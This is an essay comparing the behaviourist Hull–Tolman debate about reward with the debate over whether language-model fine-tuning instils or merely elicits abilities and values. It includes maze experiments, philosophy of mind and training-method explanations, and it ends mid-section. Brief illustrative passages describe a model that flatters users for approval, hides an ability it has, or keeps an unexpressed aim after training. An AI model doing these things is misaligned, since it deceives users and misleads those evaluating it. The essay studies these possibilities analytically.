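# What the behaviourism debate can teach about claims that fine-tuning only reshapes outputs

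## Two disputes about what reward does to a learner

Behaviourism shaped American psychology from 1913 until the 1960s. Behaviourists studied observable behaviour rather than conscious experience. Most of their experiments dealt with learning in animals, and they disagreed for decades about what a reward does. Some held that reward produces the learning, so a rat acquires the habit of turning left in a maze because food followed the left turn. Others held that the rat learns the layout of the maze by walking through it, and that the food only gives it a reason to use that knowledge.

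AI researchers now have a similar disagreement about language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers first train a model to predict text, then train it further, partly by rewarding good answers. This later training is called fine-tuning or post-training. Some researchers think fine-tuning gives the model abilities and values it lacked. Others think the model already had them, and that fine-tuning only reshapes its outputs by making some more common.

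### The psychologists

Edward Thorndike shut cats in puzzle boxes and found that they gradually escaped faster with practice. He concluded that they were forming habits by trial and error. According to the 1911 wording of his law of effect, when an animal makes several responses to the same situation, those closely followed by satisfaction become "more firmly connected with the situation" and more likely to recur, while discomfort weakens the connection. Postman (1947), in *The History and Present Status of the Law of Effect*, summarised this as "success stamps in and failure stamps out". Later psychologists used the term "reinforcement" for the strengthening of a behaviour by its consequences.

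John B. Watson named behaviourism. In *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views it* (1913), he made "the prediction and control of behavior" the goal of psychology and dropped introspection from its methods.

Clark Hull, working at Yale in the 1930s and 1940s, built the most ambitious version of stimulus-response theory, the view that learning consists in strengthening connections between situations and responses. Hull called the strength of such a connection habit strength. As Sharp (2024), in *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map*, recounts, he wanted to combine it with other quantities, such as drive, and calculate the exact probability of each response on each trial. Hull and others described the growth of a conditioned association with a simple equation:

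ΔV = β(λ − V)

Here V is the current strength of the association, λ is the highest strength the reward can support, and β is a learning rate. Each trial closes a fixed share of the gap between V and λ. If λ is 1 and β is 0.2, the strength goes from 0 to 0.2, then to 0.36, then to about 0.49. According to Sharp, Hull's tradition, which his younger colleague Kenneth Spence carried on at Iowa, dominated behavioural psychology for much of the period from the 1940s through the 1960s.

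Edward Tolman was its best-known opponent. He argued, most famously in a 1948 paper, that animals can form cognitive maps of their surroundings without reinforcement. His evidence included latent learning, in which a rat explores a maze without evident reward and shows what it has learned only later, when it has a reason to use it. Tolman also explained reward differently. According to Postman, he and his co-workers argued that the experimenter's "Right" or "Wrong", or even an electric shock, could work as a signal about the situation and need not strengthen or weaken a response.

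Critics accused both camps of arguing in a circle. Thorndike had defined a satisfying state of affairs as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to attain, so it was hard to identify one before seeing what the animal learned to do. Tolman's critics complained that he inferred the map from flexible behaviour and then used it to explain that behaviour.

In 1938, B. F. Skinner set out his account of operant conditioning, in which the consequences of an animal's initially spontaneous acts, such as pressing a lever, change how often it repeats them. Skinner did not deny that inner processes exist, but he thought them irrelevant to predicting and controlling behaviour. In 1957 he extended this approach to human speech in his book *Verbal Behavior*. The linguist Noam Chomsky reviewed it in 1959 and argued that nobody could explain how children acquire language without assuming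 innate mechanisms. Cognitive psychology, which made inner processes its main subject, displaced the behaviourist schools over the following decade.

### One arithmetic problem through the stages of training

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains the first stage of training with the question "What is 347 × 28?" (the answer is 9,716). The same question can be used to explain the later stages.

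In pretraining, the developers run the model over a vast collection of text and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it gives a higher probability to the text that comes next. Some of that text contains arithmetic problems with worked solutions. To predict the rest of a solution to 347 × 28 well, the model needs some version of the procedure, which is to multiply 347 by 20 to get 6,940, multiply 347 by 8 to get 2,776, and add the results to get 9,716. Pretraining produces a base model.

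A base model continues text, and an answer is only one possible continuation of a question. After "What is 347 × 28?" it may produce the next question on a worksheet or a pupil's wrong answer, because both occur in its training text. Even a fine-tuned model can behave like this outside its usual chat format. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a bare request for a poem about cats, it treated the request as part of a programming file and wrote the file's metadata next.

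A suitable prompt can get more useful behaviour from a base model without changing its parameters. In 2021 Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request. A base model tends to continue this text helpfully, so it will probably attempt the multiplication. This is an example of elicitation, which means making a model show an ability it already has, whether by prompting, sampling many answers or training.

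In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect examples of good answers and train the model to predict them. The method resembles pretraining but uses much less text, chosen more carefully. After this training, the model tends to answer the question with a worked solution in the style of the examples, and it no longer needs the sample conversations.

In **reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)**, the model produces several answers to the same question, and people say which they prefer. The developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these preferences, then adjust the language model so that answers with high predicted scores become more likely. If two answers both reach 9,716 and people prefer the one that explains the steps, the model will explain more often. But people who do not check the multiplication may also prefer a well-written answer that wrongly ends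 in 9,616, and the training will then favour that answer. In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) consider RLHF effective for broad qualities such as helpfulness but poorly suited to rigorous reasoning.

**Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).** Here a program compares the final number with 9,716 and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they do not. In the usual formal description, the model's situation at each step consists of the question x and the text it has written so far, and its action is the next token, a word or part of a word. When only the complete answer y earns a reward R, training tries to maximise

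J = E[R(x, y)]

which is the average reward over the answers that the model would give. With a reward of 1 or 0, this is simply the proportion of correct answers. The signal is sparse. A wrong total earns nothing, and the zero does not show which line of the working contained the mistake.

Suppose the model attempts the problem sixteen times and four attempts reach the correct answer, 9,716. Training makes answers like those four more likely, and after many rounds the model may be right nearly every time. If none of the sixteen is right, every attempt gets a reward of zero, and training has no correct answers to make more likely.

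RLHF and RLVR are similar procedures. According to Pan and colleagues, they differ mainly in what the reward represents, which is people's preferences in RLHF and a check for correctness in RLVR.

### The present dispute: abilities and values

According to Marks and colleagues, a common view among some AI developers is that models learn little that is fundamentally new in post-training. In their example, a base model trained on both good and bad computer code can write either, but often writes bad code because that is often the more probable continuation. On this view, fine-tuning the model to write good code mostly draws out a skill it already had.

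*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) presents evidence on both sides of the dispute about abilities. Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) found that a base model, given enough attempts, often solves the problems that its fine-tuned version solves, which supports the view that reinforcement learning amplifies existing abilities. In the arithmetic example, four of the sixteen attempts were already correct before the reward, and training made correct attempts common. Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025) support the view that reinforcement learning can add an ability. They trained models on separate functions, f and g, but withheld the combination f(g(x)), and reinforcement learning then taught the models to combine them. Before that step, the models were like a pupil who could work out 347 × 20 and 347 × 8, and could add, but had never put the three steps together.

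*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) warns against treating this as a disagreement about two training methods, with supervised fine-tuning drawing out old abilities and reinforcement learning creating new ones. Reinforcement learning, too, can simply make existing behaviours more likely, and a higher score after either kind of training does not show whether the model has gained a new ability.

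The other half of the dispute concerns values, meaning dispositions such as honesty or concern for people's welfare. If the model gives 9,616 and the user questions it, the model might admit the error or defend the wrong number. Developers can reward the admission, but researchers disagree about what this achieves. Marks and colleagues take the selecting side. In their account, a base model has learned to simulate many personas, characters with traits and aims of their own, and fine-tuning selects and refines one of these as the assistant. They say they are unsure how complete this account is.

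Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI come closest to the instilling side in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026). They rewarded a model for traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. The model improved on dozens of evaluations outside the training material and became harder to push into harmful behaviour. But they only partly represent the instilling side, because they also suggest that reinforcement learning may "entrench" personas, and these could be personas the model already had.

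### Who corresponds to whom

A base model corresponds to a rat that has already explored the maze, with pretraining as the exploration and the rewards of fine-tuning as the food. Tolman's position therefore corresponds to the view that fine-tuning only elicits what the model has already learned, and Hull's to the view that it instils something new.

| What reward does | Animal learning | Abilities of language models | Values of language models |
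|---|---|---|---|
| Brings out what the learner already has | Tolman | Yue and colleagues | Marks and colleagues |
| Builds what the learner comes to have | Hull | Yuan and colleagues | Jagadeesh and colleagues, in part |

Many readers will expect the opposite, because behaviourists talked about outputs and "fine-tuning only reshapes outputs" sounds like something they would say. The training method also seems behaviourist. Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues (2026), in *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence*, call reinforcement learning "in its formal structure, a behaviourist learning system". They compare a model settling into a pattern of action to a habit forming, and point out that neither behaviourism nor reinforcement learning includes the learner's internal organisation in its theory. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism*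 likewise compares training neural networks to operant shaping, in which a trainer rewards closer and closer approximations to the desired act.

These comparisons concern the method, while the claim about outputs concerns the method's effect. Anyone who says that training changed only the outputs assumes that the model also has some knowledge or character behind them, which training left unchanged. Tolman needed the same assumption to say that a rat knew the maze before its behaviour showed it. Hull also put unobserved quantities between stimulus and response, but in his theory reward acted on the habit, which was what the animal had learned.

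Tolman opposed Hull from within behaviourism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* lists both men as behaviourists, and Delmore argues in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* that Tolman's 1948 paper reopened an old quarrel among behaviourists rather than breaking with the movement. So we can't use the word "behaviourist" to distinguish the two sides in either the old dispute or the new one.

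The table has no row for Skinner or Chomsky. Skinner would have refused the question, since he saw no use in asking what lies behind a response if one can predict and control it without asking. Chomsky was concerned with how much a child must bring to language before any teaching or reward.

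## What it could mean that training only reshapes outputs

The claim that fine-tuning only reshapes a model's outputs could mean any of four things. One is trivial, and the other three concern what the model can reach, how it works inside and what it aims at. Any of these three can be true while another is false.

### Four claims

The reach claim is that training makes no new correct answers reachable. "Reachable" needs a definition, because the softmax function that language models use to compute probabilities gives nearly every string of words some chance of appearing. If any chance at all counted, training could hardly ever make an answer newly reachable. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* therefore uses the term "accessible support" for what a model can practically produce within a limited budget of sampling, search and training.

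Suppose the budget is 10,000 attempts per problem. If the base model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average, it will almost certainly find a correct answer within the budget. Suppose a harder problem takes three steps in a row, and the model has a one in ten thousand chance of getting each step right. Its chance of solving the problem is then one in a trillion per attempt, so all 10,000 attempts will almost certainly fail. If a fine-tuned model regularly solves the harder problem, the reach claim is false for that problem and budget.

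A short calculation shows how test scores can rise a great deal while the reach claim stays true. Developers often penalise the model during reinforcement learning for moving away from the base model. The paper gives the distribution of answers that best balances reward against this penalty:

q(y|x) = p₀(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here p₀ is the base model's probability of giving answer y to question x, R is the reward, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the reward is 1 or 0, as in RLVR, and β is 0.1, the odds of a correct answer grow by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A success rate of one in a thousand becomes about 96%, although the base model could already produce the answer. A rate of one in a trillion becomes about two in a hundred million. A weaker penalty would in theory raise that rate further, but sampling would almost never produce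 a correct answer to reward.

The machinery claim is that fine-tuning changes when the model uses its internal procedures, but not the procedures themselves. Fine-tuning does adjust the parameters, but the claim is about the procedures they carry out, such as multiplying by one digit. The claim is false if the fine-tuned model gets its answers by a procedure that the base model lacked.

The aims claim is that training changes how the model talks but not the ends it pursues. An aim here is what the model's behaviour works towards across many situations. Suppose a model flatters users to win their approval, and developers train it to sound candid. If it still tells people what they want to hear whenever candour would lose their approval, it still has the old aim. But if it volunteers unwelcome truths even in situations unlike any in training, the aims claim is probably false.

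On the trivial reading, the claim means that all training shows up in outputs. This is also true of a child learning French, and it doesn't show that training changes only outputs.

Three imaginary training runs show how the other claims come apart.

| Training run | Same reach? | Same machinery? | Same aims? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The base model guesses at products like 347 × 28 and gets each right in about a quarter of its attempts. Training replaces the guessing with a reliable procedure, which works only on numbers of this size. | Yes | No | Yes |
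| The base model can multiply by one digit and add, but always stops or loses its place when the numbers have twenty digits. Training gets it to carry on to the end with the same steps. | No | Yes | Yes |
| The base model can tell what a user wants to hear and mostly uses this to flatter. Training gets it to use the same knowledge to correct users' mistakes, which it occasionally did before. | Yes | Yes | No |

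Whether the machinery changed in the twenty-digit case depends on how finely one divides it. Someone who counts keeping one's place as a separate procedure will say that the machinery changed too. Anyone who makes the machinery claim therefore has to say which procedures they mean.

### Three kinds of behaviourism

The word "behaviourism" covers three doctrines, which the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Behaviorism* treats as logically distinct. Methodological behaviourism is Watson's rule that psychology should study behaviour and leave out mental states. Psychological behaviourism is a theory of learning, such as Thorndike's or Skinner's. Analytical behaviourism is a view about what mental words mean. It holds that saying Anna believes it is raining means saying what she would do in various situations, such as take an umbrella. Skinner combined all three, but accepting one doesn't require accepting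 the others. A researcher can demand a behavioural test for every statement about a model and still think that the model has inner states worth investigating.

The view about meaning is the one that makes it difficult to say that training reshapes "only" outputs. If "the model can multiply" just describes what the model would output, then training that changes all those outputs also changes the ability.

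The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle worked out the best-known version of this idea in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He describes two boys who give the same correct answer to a multiplication problem. One gives it by rote while thinking about cricket, and the other is thinking about what he is doing. Ryle looked for the difference in what each boy could and would do, much as we call glass brittle because it would shatter if struck, even if nobody ever strikes it. He denied that the difference had to be a hidden performance in the second boy's head.

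A skill shows itself in indefinitely many ways, unlike brittleness, which shows itself in more or less one. Ryle asks whether a soldier who hits the bull's-eye was lucky or skilled, and answers by looking at more shots. A marksman can hit on or near the target again when the wind strengthens or the range changes, and he can advise his neighbour. By the same test, a pupil or a model that can multiply should handle new numbers and find the mistake in someone else's working.

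The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* argues that Ryle was not a behaviourist in the present sense. He accepted that people have dreams and silent thoughts that only they can report, and he thought that no finite list of actions could spell out a belief. Still, he saw little point in looking for a mechanism behind a disposition. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defends this attitude in *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind* by arguing that one can know everything worth knowing about bank balances without any idea how the bank's machinery maintains them.

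Analytic behaviourism faces two well-known objections. The first, given by Braddon-Mitchell (1998) in *Behaviourism, analytic*, is that we normally think Brad behaves jealously because he feels jealous, but if his jealousy just is the tendency to behave that way, it can't be the cause. The second, from Roderick Chisholm, is that a behavioural translation of "believes" has to mention a desire, since believing that one has a dental appointment at two leads to turning up at two only if one also wants to go. This second problem also arises for language models. A model that answers 9,616 may be unable to multiply, or it may be able to and have some reason to hide it.

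### Pain that never shows

In *Brains and Behavior*, Putnam (1965) took this separation between state and behaviour to its limit. He imagined "super-spartans", who feel pain and dislike it as much as anyone but have trained themselves never to wince or scream, though they will still mention their pain in a pleasant voice. He then imagined people who have suppressed their reactions for so long that they no longer even talk about pain, and pretend not to know what the word means.

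If the story is coherent, "she is in pain" does not by itself imply anything about behaviour, not even about what she would normally do. Pain produces behaviour only in combination with beliefs, desires and ideals. Putnam compared pain to polio. Once doctors had found the virus, they concluded that some patients with all the symptoms had never had the disease, because they had been using the word "polio" for whatever normally caused the symptoms rather than for the symptoms themselves.

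A behaviourist can object that the story is untestable, since nobody could tell these people apart from people who feel no pain. Putnam replied that this is true only if overt behaviour is the only evidence. Suppose scientists found brain waves that a simple scheme decoded into English, and checked that the decoded text matched ordinary people's thoughts. If the silent people's waves then decoded into "This pain is intolerable," that would be good evidence of pain, because chance doesn't produce coherent English. The behaviourist may also object that Putnam has changed the meaning of "pain" to include a brain state. Putnam replied that further evidence could still overturn the conclusion, such as a second kind of wave that decoded into jokes about fooling the scientists, whereas no discovery could overturn it if brain states were part of the meaning.

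Putnam's argument makes the aims claim intelligible by showing how a model could keep an aim that it never expresses. But his silent people have a reason for their silence, and when he imagines one super-spartan giving up the ideal, that person starts to show pain in the normal way. So the pain in his example has no effect on behaviour as long as certain other states stay in place, but it could have one if they changed.

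### Block's stored conversations

Ned Block raised the opposite objection, that perfect behaviour could have no intelligence behind it. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) first gives the behaviourist the best definition Block can find, which is that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. The word "capacity" deals with Putnam's actors, since someone who hides an ability still has it. Block then argues that a system could meet even this definition without being intelligent.

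1. According to the definition, anything that has this capacity is intelligent.
2. People can type only finitely many different conversations in an hour. A large enough team could in principle list all those in which one party's replies are sensible.
3. A simple machine could store the list. After each remark it would find the conversations that begin the way this one has, pick one and type the next line. It would have the capacity.
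4. The machine isn't intelligent. If it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun and wrote it down.
5. So the capacity is not enough, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

Ryle's approach suggests testing the machine on something new, which usually exposes rote learning. Roitblat (2024), in *An Essay Concerning Machine Understanding*, compares two lawyers who passed the bar exam, one by studying law and the other by memorising the answers. He uses the comparison to argue that language models lack understanding. But an unfamiliar case would soon show which lawyer had memorised the answers, without anyone looking inside their heads. Block designed his machine so that no case is unfamiliar to it, at least for an hour.

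The behaviourist can ask for a longer conversation. Block answers that the programmers could prepare for any given length, and that people can't talk forever either. If the behaviourist replies that only death and limited memory stop people from talking indefinitely, he has to separate their memory from their capacity for language, and so starts describing what goes on inside them. He also starts describing internal processes if he requires an intelligent system to work without a search that grows explosively.

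The other obvious objection is that the list of possible conversations would be too large. By Block's rough estimate, an hour's conversation of a hundred sentences gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that a definition fails if a counterexample is even logically possible. That seems right about definitions, but behaviour is still valuable as evidence. No real machine can hold the complete list, so a model that keeps giving sensible replies in thoroughly new situations must be doing something other than looking them up.

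### What "only" has to leave out

Suppose training changed a model's outputs in every possible situation, including conversations of any length, any offer of reward and any later round of training, so that it always behaved exactly as a model with new aims would. On Ryle's view, the model would have new aims, and saying that "only" its outputs had changed would rule nothing out. Putnam's and Block's views allow someone to maintain that only the outputs changed, but for "only" to add anything, that person has to point to a fact about the model's internals, such as an old goal that its computations still represent.

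Roitblat revives a distinction that the psychologists Kenneth MacCorquodale and Paul Meehl drew in 1948, during the dispute over Hull and Tolman. An intervening variable summarises observations, as electrical resistance summarises the relation between voltage and current. A hypothetical construct is something that supposedly exists and causes what we observe, like an electron. If a model's "ability" is a summary of its test results, the results can't all change while the ability stays the same. If the ability is a hypothetical construct, it could stay the same, but the claim that it did needs evidence besides the results it is supposed to explain.

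Actual training covers far less than every situation, so the claims usually have content. Their defenders only need to say what stays the same and how it could be detected. For reach, they need to name the problems and the number of attempts. For machinery, they need to identify a procedure and a sign of it, perhaps a characteristic pattern of mistakes or a trace in the model's computations. For aims, they need to find a situation outside the training in which the old and new aims call for different actions, or evidence from inside the model that serves the same purpose as Putnam's brain waves.

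### Is reinforcement learning behaviourist?

In *Reward is not enough*, Glukhov (2022) calls the programme of explaining intelligence by reward a "reincarnation of radical behaviourism". He is criticising a paper in which David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argued that maximising reward is enough to produce perception, language and the other abilities of intelligent agents. Glukhov matches the states, actions and rewards of reinforcement learning to the stimuli, responses and reinforcement of behaviourism. Silver and colleagues had anticipated the charge, writing that reinforcement learning differs from behaviourism "in allowing an agent to construct and use internal state". One of their examples is a kitchen robot that has to remember where the utensils are. Two such robots could face the same closed cupboard and act differently because they remember different things.

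Glukhov answers that even radical behaviourists such as Skinner allowed internal states. He is right that having internal state doesn't separate the two camps, but Silver and colleagues' reply is stronger than he admits. The robot uses its memory to calculate its next move, so an engineer who wants to know why it opened that cupboard will look at the memory. Skinner would have looked at the robot's history. Both could predict the move, but they disagree about what explains it.

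The answer also depends on which behaviourism is meant. Using reinforcement learning doesn't commit researchers to the methodological rule, since they can still examine the trained model's internals. Nor does it imply anything about what words like "aim" mean. It most resembles the behaviourist theory of learning, but only partly. Gallistel (1998), in *Behaviourism, methodological and scientific*, lists three assumptions that radical behaviourists made about learning: organisms have no innate principles to guide it, a single general-purpose process does all of it, and what changes is the relation between stimuli and responses. Reinforcement learning fits the idea of a general-purpose process well. But a language model doesn't start fine-tuning without guidance, because it brings everything it learned in pretraining.

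The charge is most accurate about the reward itself. If a program checks only the final number, both of Ryle's boys get a reward of 1 for the right answer. Eponon and colleagues conclude that the framework can't distinguish a system that has learned the rules from one that has memorised the responses. That is true for any single rewarded answer, though testing the systems on new problems can often reveal the difference. A reward that depends only on outputs may still change the mechanisms or aims that produce them.

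## Learning without reward in the maze experiments

Tolman argued that a rat can know a maze before its behaviour shows that knowledge. His evidence came mainly from experiments in which hungry rats ran a maze for days without finding food at the end. The experimenters then put food there and tracked the rats' errors.

### Three experiments

Hugh Blodgett published the first important experiment in 1929. His maze had six units, each with a choice between the way forward and a blind alley, and he counted how often the rats entered the blind alleys. One group found food in the end box from the first day, another from the third day and another from the seventh. *Aprendizaje sin reforzamiento* (Croake, 1973), a review of this research, reports that the last group made as many errors on the seventh day as on the first. Once these rats had found food, they almost immediately did as well as the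 rats that had found it from the first day.

In 1930 Tolman and Charles Honzik used a longer maze of 14 units and ran three groups of hungry rats for 17 days. The first group always found food at the end, the second never did, and the third found it from day 11 onwards. A textbook figure, Macmillan's *Latent Learning*, plots the errors. The always-fed rats improved steadily and the never-fed rats improved a little. The third group's errors dropped sharply on day 12, after a single meal in the maze. Over the last week these rats seem to have made fewer errors than the always-fed group, although they had found food on ten fewer days.

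Kenneth Spence and Ronald Lippitt changed the rats' needs instead of the contents of the maze. In an experiment they reported in 1940, rats that had already eaten and drunk their fill ran a Y-shaped maze with food in one arm and water in the other. Spence and Lippitt then made the rats that had preferred the food arm thirsty and those that had preferred the water arm hungry, so repeating the old preference would have led to the wrong arm. Significantly more rats than expected by chance took the correct arm. The next day Spence and Lippitt reversed the needs, and the rats failed to change arms.

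### Tolman's argument, step by step

The argument from Blodgett's and Honzik's mazes runs as follows.

1. When food appeared, the rats' errors fell at once.
2. The fall was too fast for the rats to have learned the route in that time.
3. So they had learned it earlier, on the runs without food.
4. Nothing had rewarded them on those runs, so reward affected only the use of what they knew.

The first step has mostly held up. Croake lists six experiments of this kind that found the effect and two that did not. He suggests that the two failed because they used dry food instead of Blodgett's wet mash and, in one case, because the rats had already run other mazes.

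But some of the learning was visible before the food appeared. *The Effects of Blinds and Frequency in Latent Learning* (Philip Jensen, 1957) points out that unrewarded rats learn to avoid blind alleys, sometimes within fifteen minutes. Blodgett had chosen the word "latent" because the learning was supposed to be hidden. By the 1950s, Jensen notes, researchers cared more about whether learning needed a reward.

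The second step depends on the comparison with the always-fed rats. In the equation for habit growth given earlier, a habit with a learning rate of 0.2 needs 11 rewarded runs to reach 90% of its full strength. At a rate of 0.9, it would need only one. But at that rate the always-fed rats should also have mastered the maze almost at once, and they took many days.

A critic could still argue that ten days in the maze made the late-fed rats faster learners, perhaps by making them calmer. Jensen objects that Blodgett's design cannot rule this out. When rats first find food after ten days of running the maze, they differ from beginners in how familiar they are with it, how much they have been handled and possibly how hungry they are.

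In a fairer comparison, G. W. Haney in 1931 let one group of rats explore a maze freely for 72 hours over four nights, while a control group spent the nights in a plain rectangular alley. When both groups then ran the maze for food, the explorers made half as many errors at first and continued to make fewer through 18 days of trials.

John Seward's 1949 experiment gives stronger support for the third step. He let rats explore a T-shaped maze for half an hour on each of three days. On the fourth day, after a last short exploration and a wait, he put each rat directly into one of the two end boxes, where it found food. He then moved it to the start of the maze. Most of the rats ran to the box where they had just eaten. Rats that had never explored the maze did no better than chance.

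Seward's rats had not run to the food, so the food could not have strengthened a turn to the left or right. They must have learned where the box was and, separately, that it held food, and then combined the two. Their choices fell to chance when Seward removed either the distinctive cues inside the maze or the view of the room outside it.

### Was there really no reward?

The fourth step is the weakest, because even an empty maze may contain something a rat finds rewarding. *Tell me why*, a 2024 paper on episodic memory, attributes the slight improvement of Tolman and Honzik's never-fed rats to the small reward of getting out of the maze. In 1951, Kenneth MacCorquodale and Paul Meehl let hungry rats explore a copy of Blodgett's maze for two days without food or water. The rats afterwards tended to avoid the blind alleys, and MacCorquodale and Meehl concluded that escaping from a dead end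 had been the reinforcement.

Some experiments make such rewards an unlikely explanation. In 1940, C. E. Buxton put rats into a maze and took them out at various points, so that they would not associate leaving the maze with the end box. He then let each hungry rat eat a few bites in that box before placing it at the start, and the rats still showed that they had learned the way. In Seward's maze, any pleasure in leaving should have favoured both arms about equally, so it cannot easily explain why a rat chose the arm where it had just eaten.

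Jensen doubted that either reward or a cognitive map explained the learning. He thought that rats grow tired of the cues in blind alleys, where they are confined, and so come to avoid them. Rats that had explored a maze with blind alleys for six hours did better than controls once he introduced food. Rats that had explored only the correct path, or a honeycomb of alleys with no dead ends, showed no benefit. The honeycomb result is some evidence against Tolman's view, because those rats had as much chance to learn a layout as the others, but it is not decisive, since knowing the layout helps less when many routes lead to the food.

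Even if the empty maze contained no reward at all, the claim in step 4 that reward affected *only* the use of knowledge is too strong, because on day 11 the rats also learned that there was food in the end box. The experiments show that rats can learn a route without food, but they don't show that food never teaches anything.

A method from reinforcement learning, the successor representation, separates these two kinds of learning. For each place in the maze, the learner stores how soon and how often it can expect to reach every other place. The value of being at place s is then

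V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) · R(s′)

where M(s, s′) is the expected number of future visits to place s′, with later visits counting for less, and R(s′) is the reward found there. Suppose each step of delay reduces the value by a tenth, and the run ends at the food box. If the correct alley is one step from the box, its value for M is 0.9. If a rat in the blind alley needs three steps, because it has to walk back first, the value is 0.729. As long as the box is empty, R is 0 and neither alley is worth anything. When food with a reward of 1 appears, the alleys are immediately worth 0.9 and 0.729, although M has not changed at all.

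The 2026 paper *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* applies this method to the maze experiments. It starts from the finding that the way animals get to know a maze strongly affects how fast they later learn to find the reward. The method suits that finding because M depends on the routes the animal has taken. The method also shows that latent learning does not prove that rats have maps. If someone blocked the usual path, a learner with only M could not work out a detour until it had gathered new experience.

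### A mixed record

By 1951 there were enough of these experiments for Donald Thistlethwaite to write a critical review with 76 references. He sorted the experiments into four types, which Croake later used to list the studies that had found latent learning and those that had not.

| Procedure | Found it | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Rats run the maze without food, which then appears (Blodgett) | 6 | 2 |
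| Rats explore freely before food appears (Haney, Buxton, Seward) | 9 | 2 |
| Sated rats run past food or water, then become hungry or thirsty (Spence and Lippitt) | 6 | 2 |
| Hungry or thirsty rats run past something they do not need at the time, then their need changes | 6 | 11 |

These counts are rough. Croake counts one experiment as a success although its results were not statistically significant. He also makes excuses for most of the failures, such as too few rats, dry biscuits, or a cage mate waiting behind the end box, and is less critical of the successes. Still, the results in the first two rows support Tolman fairly consistently, and the failures in the last row have something in common.

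In many of those experiments the rats had trained under a strong need. Thirsty rats learned to run to the water, and they often kept running there when they were later hungry, even though they had passed food on the other side. E. L. Walker tested whether such rats knew where the food was but went to the water out of habit. After ten days of training, 95% of his thirsty rats chose the water side. He then removed the water for seven days, until the rats chose each side about half the time. When he made them hungry, significantly more of them chose the side with food. So at least some of the rats that failed such tests may have known where the food was. This explanation is only useful if experimenters test it as Walker did, because anyone can blame habit after a failed experiment.

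### Hull's incentive term

Hull could not ignore a sudden improvement after one meal. In his earlier theory, the tendency to make a response, which he called reaction potential, was drive multiplied by habit strength. He later added incentive, the value that the animal places on the outcome:

reaction potential = drive × incentive × habit strength

UTEP's *Kenneth Spence*, a set of teaching notes, explains the terms. Drive is a state such as hunger. Habit strength depends mainly on how many times reinforcement has followed the response. Better or more plentiful food raises incentive, which makes a hungry rat run faster. Hull also subtracted a term for inhibition.

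Suppose ten days of trivial rewards, such as leaving the maze, have given a rat a habit strength of 0.6 for the correct turn and 0.5 for the blind alley. Its drive is 1. With an empty end box the incentive is 0.1, so the reaction potentials are 0.06 and 0.05. Hull assumed that these potentials fluctuate from moment to moment, and the fluctuations can easily outweigh a difference of 0.01. If food raises the incentive to 1, the potentials become 0.6 and 0.5. The gap is now ten times as large and the rat makes far fewer errors, although its habits have not changed.

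This works because the size of the reward now affects incentive and no longer limits the strength of the habit. Small rewards can slowly build a habit that shows only when the reward is large. Meehl and MacCorquodale gave a similar explanation using drive. They proposed that finding food makes the maze itself arouse an extra drive on the next run, which multiplies small differences between existing habits. Their account correctly implies that rats begin to avoid blind alleys before they find any food.

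The incentive term lets a reinforcement theory explain the finding, but adding it meant that Hull had to accept most of Tolman's distinction between learning and performance. A change in reward could now transform what a rat did without changing its habits. Hull also still needed some reinforcement on every unrewarded run to build those habits. If anything from leaving a box to being picked up can count as reinforcement once learning has occurred, no experiment can show learning without it. Critics had already found this circularity in Thorndike's satisfying states. Hull's followers could avoid it by showing independently that an event works as a reward, for example by testing whether rats come to prefer a box from which an experimenter always removes them.

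An experiment by Tolman and Henry Gleitman in 1949 gave further evidence against the theory. They gave rats food in both end boxes of a T-shaped maze, with the same number of visits to each side. They then took the boxes to another room, fed each rat in one and gave it an electric shock in the other. Back in the maze two hours later, 22 of the 25 rats turned away from the side where the shock box stood. Both turns had led to food equally often, so a difference in habit strength is an unlikely explanation.

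Hull's theory had one way to explain such cases, the anticipatory goal response. A rat that has often eaten in a box may begin to make small eating movements before it gets there, and feeling these movements can affect what it does next. A fearful response could work in a similar way. But this explains the rats' choice only if the cues at the junction trigger a response suited to what lies down each arm, which is much the same role that expectations played in Tolman's theory.

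Spence abandoned Hull's claim that habits need reward to form. According to UTEP, he held that a habit grows because a response occurs in a situation, whether or not reinforcement follows, and that reinforcement affects only incentive. He also added drive and incentive before multiplying the sum by habit strength, so hunger alone could keep a rat moving when the incentive was zero, whereas Hull's formula would have made the reaction potential zero. Hull's leading successor thus agreed with Tolman that reward was unnecessary for this kind of learning, but still thought that rats learned a connection between stimulus and response.

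The National Academy of Sciences (2024) memoir of Tolman credits him with exposing confusions in the belief that learning needs rewards, and then with exposing the vagueness of a separate belief, that all learned associations connect stimuli to responses. The question of whether learning needs rewards matters most for the dispute over fine-tuning.

### The textbook story

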